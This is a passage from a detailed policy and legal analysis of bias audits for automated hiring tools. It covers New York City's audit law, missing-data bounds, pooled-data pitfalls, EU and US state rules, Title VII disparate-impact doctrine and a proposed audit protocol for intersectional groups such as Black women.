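The auditor must state how many applicants the tables exclude because their race or sex is unknown. The city does not let auditors infer the missing characteristics from names or addresses. This rule avoids the errors of methods such as BISG, but it leaves data missing when applicants decline to answer.

Even a small gap can matter for a combined group. In *Auditing the Audits*, the largest study of published audits under the law, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated how far missing answers could move each ratio. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie in the range

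$$\frac{s}{a+x} \le \text{rate} \le \frac{s+x}{a+x}.$$

If the hiring tool had also screened 200 people of unknown race and sex, the selection rate for Black women could be anywhere from 14.4% to 34.4%, and its ratio to the rate for Black men could be from 0.42 to 1.01. Both ends of each range assume that all 200 were Black women. The low end assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the high end that it selected all of them. These extremes are unlikely, but neither the number of unknown applicants nor the published ratio shows how unlikely.

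A more realistic danger is that rejected applicants reply less often than selected ones. In the earlier example, 90% of the selected Black women answered, but only half of the rejected ones did. The employer could satisfy the rule by publishing a ratio of 0.83 with a note that 342 applicants were unknown, although the true ratio was 0.53.

If an employer has too few records for what the rule calls a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data. The city has set no standard for statistical significance in these audits. Its only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where the data came from and why the auditor needed it.

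### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues searched for published audits for more than a year. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that appeared between July 2023 and early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies have applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

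The low number does not prove that most employers are breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the rule covers their tools. It covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion based on other factors. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

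In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios were all in the tables by race or combined group, not in those by sex. Some probably reflect chance in small groups. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the ratios in a smaller collection were above 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% figure because a full audit has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would have at least one ratio below 0.8.

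Auditors often used the 2% option to omit ratios for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Nearly all auditors tested only the characteristics the law requires.

Missing data was a wider problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Where audits disclosed the number of unknowns, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question. When Gerchick and colleagues instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in proportion to the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

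Readers could learn almost nothing about the tool from some audits. About 16% of the reports used test data. One of these used scores from a random number generator, and another had identical selection rates for every group. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which jobs the tool had screened for. Auditors also disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparator, and 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible under the rule's definition. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when data on race or sex was missing for most applicants.

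### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city relied mainly on complaints, but its hotline operators misrouted 75% of the Comptroller's test calls. City officials found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

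The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, such as training staff to handle complaints and asking employers to demonstrate their tools. These changes may lead more employers to publish audits, but they won't make the audits more informative where the rule allows pooling, test data and the median score.

The audit requirements don't seem to have changed in 2026. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change the requirements for private employers.

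### How pooled results can hide disparities in individual jobs

Pooling is the weakness with the best evidence. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses real decisions from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees, then used it to label applicants "recommend" or "do not recommend". The data covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

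Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is about 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same reassuring result in an earlier analysis.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, which they argue is how the federal Guidelines should apply. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. About 10.6% of the positions they tested had adverse impact on Black applicants, and 5.3% had adverse impact on Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and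 15% of those from Asian people. If these applications had been recommended at the same rate as those from the most recommended group, another 11,513 from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have been recommended.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out in the average. Averaging hides a low selection rate for Black women in the same way, within the overall rates for women and for Black people. New York's guidance explicitly allows employers to rely on pooled data from companies that hire for different types of positions.

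The researchers also tested combined groups, though they gave the results less prominence.

| Group | Recommended, all positions | Positions with adverse impact | Share of group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Men | 55.7% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Black applicants | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 9.7% | 35.4% |
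| Asian applicants | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 5.2% | 19.5% |

Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women, although a test by sex alone would have found almost nothing. This difference is not good evidence of intersectional discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues describe the disparities for combined groups as similar to those by race, whatever the applicant's gender. White women are at 58.2% and white men at 58.3%, and the interaction effect for Black women across all positions is about 1 percentage point in their favor. The share of applications that went to positions with adverse impact is higher for combined groups than for Black applicants as a whole, at least partly because the test compares each group with the most recommended group, whose rate tends to be higher when there are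 more groups.

The study has other limits. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers did not infer it, so they expect that they undercounted adverse impact. The data come from one company, whose games may behave differently from résumé screeners, and many of the applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal role. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the models predicted job performance. None of this weakens the main finding about pooling, which depends only on how the auditor groups the decisions.

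The finding is more worrying because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. A separate study, which the company funded, had confirmed that seven models were trained with a constraint against adverse impact. Evidently, meeting such a constraint in development did not guarantee that a model would also meet it with real applicants.

Testing each job separately makes the shortage of data worse. The figures imply an average of about 89 applications per position from Black people, and only about 39 from Black women. Detecting even the large gap in the hiring example takes about 114 people per group. Auditors could publish pooled results to show how the tool performs overall and separate results to show which jobs need attention. They could mark the smallest groups as unresolved.

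### California and Colorado

No other major law on automated hiring requires a table like New York's. The position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Law | Status | Must anyone test for bias? | Must the test cover combinations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Yes, every year | Yes, but only sex with race or ethnicity |
| California employment regulations | In force since October 2025 | No, but testing counts as evidence | No |
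| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Apparently not | No |
| EU AI Act | Applies to hiring systems from December 2, 2027 | Yes, developers must examine their data | Not stated |

Under the California Civil Rights Council's employment discrimination rules, an employer's testing of an automated decision system, or lack of testing, is relevant evidence if someone brings a claim. This includes how recent and thorough the testing was and what the employer did about the results. Unlike New York's law, the rules do not require testing, but they do require employers to keep data from these systems for four years.

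The California rules cover every characteristic in the state's employment law, including age and disability. Since that law now protects any combination of characteristics, an employer that tested only one characteristic at a time would have weak evidence against a Black woman's claim of discrimination based on race and sex together. Employers therefore have a reason to test combinations, but they don't have to do so or publish their results.

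Colorado has moved away from regulating bias directly. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The new law, signed on May 14, 2026, drops that requirement, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes its focus as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. A rejected applicant may therefore learn that a tool influenced the decision even though no one has checked how the tool treats people like her. When the governor signed the law, a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could still have delayed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

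### The European Union

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems for recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to check training and testing data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Developers must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Other provisions require them to describe in technical documents how they measured potentially discriminatory impacts and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups.

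The Act does not specify the groups, a metric or a threshold, and Article 10 does not mention combinations. A developer could argue that it need only check one ground at a time, because after Parris the EU's directives mostly require a claimant to prove discrimination on a single ground. The reference to fundamental rights supports a broader reading, since a system can harm Black women's right to equal treatment whether or not a directive gives them a combined claim. Technical standards or court rulings may eventually settle the point, but for now it is safer for a developer to test combinations.

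These duties do not yet apply to hiring systems. The AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. These systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment.

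European auditors also need permission to hold the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats sex and age as ordinary personal data, but allows organizations to process data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation only under specific exceptions. An auditor can therefore usually compare women with men, but needs one of these exceptions to compare Black women with other groups.

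In its original form, the AI Act let developers of high-risk systems process specially protected data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers had to show that other data, including artificial or anonymized data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the protected data, keep it from other organizations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended.

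The Omnibus extends this legal basis to some further bias-detection work, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission had proposed opening it to companies that use AI systems as well as those that develop them, and to systems outside the high-risk class. Including companies that use AI matters for hiring because the developer may never see who applies to a particular employer. But the legal basis only permits organizations to process sensitive data and does not oblige employers to ask applicants about their ethnicity or disability. If an employer has never asked about ethnicity, its auditor still can't report results for Black women.

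## Using audit results to meet a legal standard

Audit laws mostly do not specify which results are unlawful, so an audit usually has legal force only when someone uses it in a discrimination claim. Suppose one of the 656 Black women whom the hiring tool rejected sues the employer for disparate impact under Title VII, in a court that accepts claims by combined groups. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, she must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, she can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

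The federal government now reads these requirements in a way that favors employers. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, allows disparate impact claims only as a way to "smoke out" practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Courts don't have to follow it, so the claimant's judge could keep to the older reading or find the new one persuasive.

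### Identifying the practice

The claimant could challenge the whole tool or just its penalty for career gaps. Title VII generally requires her to isolate the practice that causes the disparity, but a court may treat a decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis. A model that combines hundreds of features seems a good candidate for this exception, although the employer could argue that its engineers can vary each feature separately.

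Selection rates from each step of the hiring process show whether the gap arises in the tool or later, when recruiters take over. Testing the tool with constructed résumés can show why the gap arises. In the earlier example, 73% of Black women and 20% of Black men had career gaps, and the penalty for those gaps explained the whole difference between their selection rates. The Office of Legal Counsel wants specific facts about causation in the complaint itself. Few rejected applicants could supply those facts at that point, because applicants can't run the tool or see how it treated anyone else.

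The employer may respond that it hired many Black people overall. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), a state agency's written test screened out a disproportionate number of Black candidates, but the agency then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final result did not excuse the test. Teal did not involve combined groups, but its reasoning should make it harder for an employer to justify Black women's losses by pointing to Black men's gains.

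### Showing a disparity

Courts often express a gap in standard deviations. If the tool selected a share *p* of everyone in two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the figure is

$$z = \frac{\text{gap in selection rates}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\dfrac{1}{n_1}+\dfrac{1}{n_2}\right)}}.$$

In two 1977 cases, about juries and teacher hiring, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes chance an unlikely explanation. Many lower courts use two, which is close to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In the full hiring example, Black women's selection rate is nearly eight standard deviations below everyone else's. That gap would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 59,048 groups that ten yes-or-no characteristics can form, which raises the threshold to about 4.9 standard deviations.

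In the audit of 200 applicants, the same calculation gives only 1.1, so the difference is not statistically significant, even though the impact ratio of 0.56 for Black women fails the four-fifths rule. The rule is unreliable here because it doesn't account for group size. A tool that gave 16 Black women and 24 Black men the same 30% chance of selection would still fail the rule for Black women about a third of the time. The tool in the example, which gives them chances of 18% and 34%, would pass about 22% of the time.

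When groups are very large, the significance test is a weaker guide than the impact ratio. Given 100,000 people in each group, rates of 30% and 29.5% differ by 2.4 standard deviations, though the impact ratio is 0.98. Some courts accept such small gaps as sufficient evidence of a disparity. In Jones v. City of Boston (2014), a federal appeals court found a sufficient disparity in a drug test that nearly all Black and white police officers had passed, because the difference in failure rates was statistically significant. Other courts have also asked whether a gap is large enough to matter. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, warn that machine learning researchers give the four-fifths rule more weight than it has in law.

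Under the agencies' 1979 answers on the Uniform Guidelines, officials will not assume adverse impact from small numbers if chance could easily explain the gap. They also consider it inappropriate to act if choosing one different person would put the disadvantaged group ahead. In the small audit, selecting one more Black woman and one fewer Black man would still leave Black women behind, at 25% against 29%, so the employer can rely only on the possibility of chance. But under the Guidelines, an employer with too few selections should keep collecting data until the answer is clear.

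A court may also consider how the claimant chose her group. In Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works (2017), laid-off workers aged fifty and over relied on an expert who had compared several overlapping age bands. The trial judge excluded the evidence, partly because the expert had not corrected for multiple testing, but the appeals court found that the judge had been too strict and sent the question back. A court may therefore accept uncorrected results from an expert who tested a handful of plausible groups, but probably not from one who searched thousands. In that case, the expert should confirm the result on fresh data.

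### Pooling over time or across employers

When one employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in the same way in similar circumstances elsewhere. Adding up raw totals is risky, because a change in the mix of jobs can create or hide a gap. The safer method compares people within each year or job and combines the results:

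$$z = \frac{\sum_j (a_j - e_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_j v_j}}, \qquad e_j = \frac{n_j S_j}{T_j}, \qquad v_j = \frac{n_j m_j S_j (T_j - S_j)}{T_j^2 (T_j - 1)}.$$

In year *j*, *n*ⱼ Black women and *m*ⱼ Black men applied, for a total of *T*ⱼ applicants. The tool selected *S*ⱼ of them, including *a*ⱼ Black women. Under chance alone, the number of Black women selected would have expected value *e*ⱼ and variance *v*ⱼ.

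In the small audit, the tool selected 3 Black women when the expected number was 4.4, a shortfall of one standard deviation. Pooling four years of identical results would bring the shortfall to two standard deviations, and pooling nine years would bring it to three. But the vendor will probably have replaced the model several times by then, and the employer could argue that results from an old version are weak evidence about the one that rejected the claimant. Some people may also have applied every year, which would make the pooled evidence look stronger than it is.

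Pooling data across employers produces a large sample faster and suits a claim against the tool's vendor. But a pooled average can hide one employer's poor results, as can happen under New York's audit law, so an auditor should calculate each employer's gap first and pool the data only if the gaps are similar.

### Justifying the practice as job-related

Under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has adverse impact should validate it by showing that its scores predict job performance, that it samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that the paperwork is excessive, with 34 "essential" items for the first kind of study alone.

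The most relevant audit output is calibration within the group. If Black women do better in the job than their scores predict, the employer's defense is weaker. Employers usually lack data on how rejected applicants would have performed. If the employer eventually hired 40 of the 144 Black women the tool selected, the audit would have to use their performance to estimate that of all 800 who applied. The 40 aren't a random sample, and even if they were, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points.

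Under the new federal reading, this gap in the evidence would hardly matter. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related, and would hold an employer liable only for arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. An employer could defend the penalty for career gaps without any data, by arguing that skills fade. The argument for this reading draws heavily on Supreme Court cases about housing and voting, and is hard to reconcile with the words "business necessity" in a statute that puts the burden of proof on the employer.

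### Offering a less discriminatory alternative

Suppose the claimant's expert retrains the tool, changing its selection rate from 40% to 33% for applicants without a career gap and from 10% to 25% for those with one. Assume also that a third of white men and 27% of white women have career gaps, which fits their original selection rates. The results are then as follows.

| Group | Original rate | Retrained rate | Change in people selected |
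|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 30.0% | 30.3% | +13 |
| White women | 32.0% | 30.9% | −45 |
| Black men | 34.0% | 31.4% | −31 |
| Black women | 18.0% | 27.1% | +73 |

The employer would interview almost the same number of people, and the lowest impact ratio would rise from 0.53 to 0.86. The expert must also show that the new version chooses equally good workers. Even if the employer had performance data on 3,000 separate people chosen by each version, the margin of error on the difference between the versions would be about 2.5 percentage points. The Office of Legal Counsel would resolve that doubt in the employer's favor, since it considers an alternative inadequate if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

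The Office also wants every claimant to provide an alternative. The statute seems to require one only if the employer has justified its practice. The change would matter a great deal in cases about AI, because a claimant usually can't build an alternative without access to the employer's data, and perhaps the model. Chien and colleagues list five problems on which enforcement cases most need help from researchers, and one is finding an equally accurate, less discriminatory algorithm.

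### Whether an employer may repair the tool

An employer that finds the 18% rate in its own audit might want to fix the tool before anyone sues. But the 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cutoffs, because of race or sex, so the employer can't simply add points to Black women's scores or lower their cutoff. Multicalibration may also violate the Act if it corrects a score according to the applicant's group, even when the correction makes the score more accurate.

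A developer can instead use race and sex during training, to penalize models with large gaps between groups, and leave both out of the finished model. Two applicants with the same record then get the same score. Chien and colleagues write that scholars still disagree about systems that take account of race. Some consider them unlawful disparate treatment, while others accept them with safeguards.

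Researchers including the computer scientist Emily Black and the law professor Pauline Kim have argued that searching for a less discriminatory model avoids most of this difficulty. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but select different people. They already choose among them for reasons such as speed or cost, and no applicant is entitled to be judged by the one built first. The retrained tool in the example would be one of these models. If the employer adopts it because career gaps predict performance poorly, the employer also has an ordinary business reason for the change.

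The main precedent against repairs is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for disparate impact if it had used the results. But New Haven acted after firefighters had taken the exam, knowing that promotions depended on it. The same judgment allows an employer to consider, before using a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Choosing a model before it screens anyone looks much more like designing a test than discarding its results.

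The Office of Legal Counsel rejects this distinction and considers even a neutral change intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. One of the authorities it cites is a dissent. Under its position, an employer may be discriminating if it adopts an equally effective alternative because it has less impact, even though refusing that alternative is evidence of discrimination. White women and Black men, who lose interviews under the retrained tool, could sue on the ground that adopting it was discrimination.

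According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action in June 2026, so employers can no longer defend later actions by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith. The safest course is probably to choose among models before using any of them, keep race and sex out of the finished model, and record the job-related reasons for the choice.

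### The same claim in Europe

EU claimants must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. For indirect discrimination, the employer must show that it had a legitimate aim and that its means were appropriate and necessary. British law has a similar structure. The main difference from US law is that the employer must address less discriminatory alternatives when showing that its means were necessary, whereas in the United States the claimant must prove that such an alternative exists.

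| Issue | Title VII | Federal opinion of June 2026 | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Claimant proves it | Claimant also gives specific facts in the complaint | Claimant shows the practice disadvantages the group |
| Justification | Employer shows business necessity | Employer shows a reasonable purpose | Employer shows a legitimate aim and proportionate means |
| Alternative | Claimant, if the employer justifies the practice | Claimant, in every case | Employer, as part of its justification |

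Under British law, a claimant who faces an opaque system also has less to prove. In Essop v. Home Office (2017), ethnic minority candidates passed a civil service test at about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and older candidates at about 37% of the rate for younger ones. Nobody knew why, and the UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gaps. A Black woman could therefore rely on selection rates without showing which features the tool penalizes, although the uncertainty over combined indirect discrimination would remain.

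European courts have no four-fifths rule. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that this is deliberate, because EU legislation is kept general so that each member state can apply it to local conditions. The size of the disparity required depends on the kind of harm, whether it falls on a minority, and whether it reflects a longer history of injustice in that country. Choosing which groups to compare is also partly a political judgment. They think judges should make that judgment case by case, rather than software developers fixing it in code, and call this approach "contextual equality".

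"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" acknowledges that courts have used contradictory tests and that, without a standard, a developer can choose the metric that makes its system look best. It therefore proposes a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point for judges. This statistic compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted, among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

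Black women are 9.4% of the applicants the hiring tool rejected and 4.7% of those it selected. But in the version that relies only on career gaps, the disparity disappears when an auditor compares applicants with gaps to each other and applicants without gaps to each other. This comparison would assume that penalizing career gaps is legitimate, which is what the court has to decide. The proposal helps present evidence consistently, but a judge must still decide which factors auditors may condition on.

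A claimant may avoid the question of justification by showing direct discrimination, which EU law rarely allows to be justified and which doesn't require intent. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, suggest two tests for a model that doesn't use the protected characteristic itself. The model must contain a criterion that is inextricably linked to the characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex, and must use it to someone's disadvantage. They point out that such a link may appear only when several features combine. Career gaps would fail the first test here, because only about 18% of applicants with them are Black women.

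### Who should bear the cost of uncertainty

A claimant must prove a disparity, so she loses if the sample is too small to show one. A regulator could reverse this burden by requiring developers to certify, before they sell a tool, that no group faces a large disparity. This would make the pessimist's test a legal requirement. The sample of 16 Black women would then count against the developer, because it is too small to rule out a large disparity.

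Certifying a tool takes more data than proving a disparity. A claimant needs about 114 people in each group to prove the hiring tool's 16-point gap. Suppose instead that a tool's true selection rate is 30% for both Black women and Black men. Its developer needs about 590 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the impact ratio is above 0.8, with a 5% risk of certifying a tool whose ratio is exactly 0.8. In a pool like the one in the example, that means about 7,400 applicants. A large vendor could collect enough data for Black women, but no one could for every combination of race, sex, age and disability, so a rule that required it would in effect ban automated screening.

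There is still a good argument for placing more of the burden on employers and vendors, because they hold the records, can ask applicants for missing information and decide how long to keep it. A rejected applicant can do none of this. Under the Guidelines, officials may already infer adverse impact for race and sex separately if an employer has failed to keep the required records and a group is underrepresented in its workforce. A regulator could extend that approach by requiring certification for combined groups with enough people and continued data collection for the rest. Courts could reasonably continue to require proof before holding anyone liable, since a shortage of data is not itself discrimination.

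### The US federal retreat

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, aims to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order tells agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Justice Department presented its June 2026 opinion as a way of carrying out the order. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the department and the EEOC had already dropped disparate-impact theory in civil rights cases by then.

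Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding all federal agencies. Under either view, the opinion does not bind courts, and applicants can still sue under Title VII and state law.

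The EEOC has continued to withdraw older policies. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda scheduled the end of the Uniform Guidelines' interpretive rules for November 2026, effective January 2027.

Evidence may also become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual workforce reports it has collected from larger employers since 1966. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, note that the agency has used the reports to set priorities and inform investigations. The reports count employees by race and sex together, so they are one of the few national sources on Black women in particular kinds of jobs. They do not cover applicants,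 but the Guidelines' separate recordkeeping requirements do, and the government has renewed its approval of those requirements until June 2029, according to another notice from DirectEmployers (2026).

Several states have moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that cover automated hiring tools, and New York State wrote the doctrine into its human rights law. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. The executive order directed the attorney general to look for grounds on which federal law might override state disparate impact rules, so these laws may face challenges.

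### Mobley v. Workday

Private lawsuits therefore matter more than they used to. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used software from Workday, and got none of them. He sued Workday in 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied, which supported the inference that software had made the decision.

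Mobley's complaint names race, age and disability, but it treats them as separate grounds and does not appear to allege that older, disabled Black applicants face a distinct disadvantage. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed nationwide on behalf of applicants aged forty and over. That makes the case much larger, but comparing all older applicants with younger ones could hide a disparity that affects only older Black applicants. The age claim has one advantage, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left disparate impact under the age discrimination statute out of its opinion.

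In an earlier case that came closer to a combined ground, the EEOC alleged that recruiting software at iTutor, an online tutoring company, rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A woman of 57 would have been rejected when a man of the same age would not. The rule was explicit, so finding it didn't require a statistical audit. The agency sued only for age discrimination, and the company settled. The case is one of the 15 enforcement actions over algorithms that Chien and colleagues examined.

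### A workable audit protocol

An auditor who wants results that can stand up in court should make most of the important choices before seeing any outcomes.

1. Write down the decision, the model version, the actual cutoff, the comparators and the groups to test. For the hiring tool, the list should include every combination of race and sex, and any others that complaints or earlier research suggest, such as women over forty.
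2. Report each group's numbers separately for each job, including how many applicants' characteristics are unknown. Give the unweighted gap and impact ratio with 95% intervals, and correct for the number of groups on the list.
3. State the smallest gap that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting in each group.
4. Search for other badly treated groups separately, using part of the data, and test any that turn up on the rest. Label these results as products of a search.
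5. List the groups that the audit could not assess, with the reason and the amount of data it would take.
6. For each confirmed disparity, find the features responsible, check whether they predict performance, and keep a record of the alternatives considered.

Suppose the employer in the full example recorded age but not disability, and the tool selected 3 of the 16 Black women over sixty. Part of the report might look like this, using Black men as the comparator and showing intervals before any correction.

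| Group | Applicants | Impact ratio (95% interval) | Smallest gap detectable | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 4,000 | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.03) | 4 points | No large disparity |
| Black women | 800 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.63) | 6 points | Disparity |
| Black women over sixty | 16 | 0.55 (0.20 to 1.53) | About 23 points | Unresolved |
| Disabled Black women | Unknown | – | – | Not assessed: disability not recorded |

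The employer can see from the last two rows what data to collect next. Because of those rows, it also cannot cite the audit as evidence that the tool treats those women fairly.
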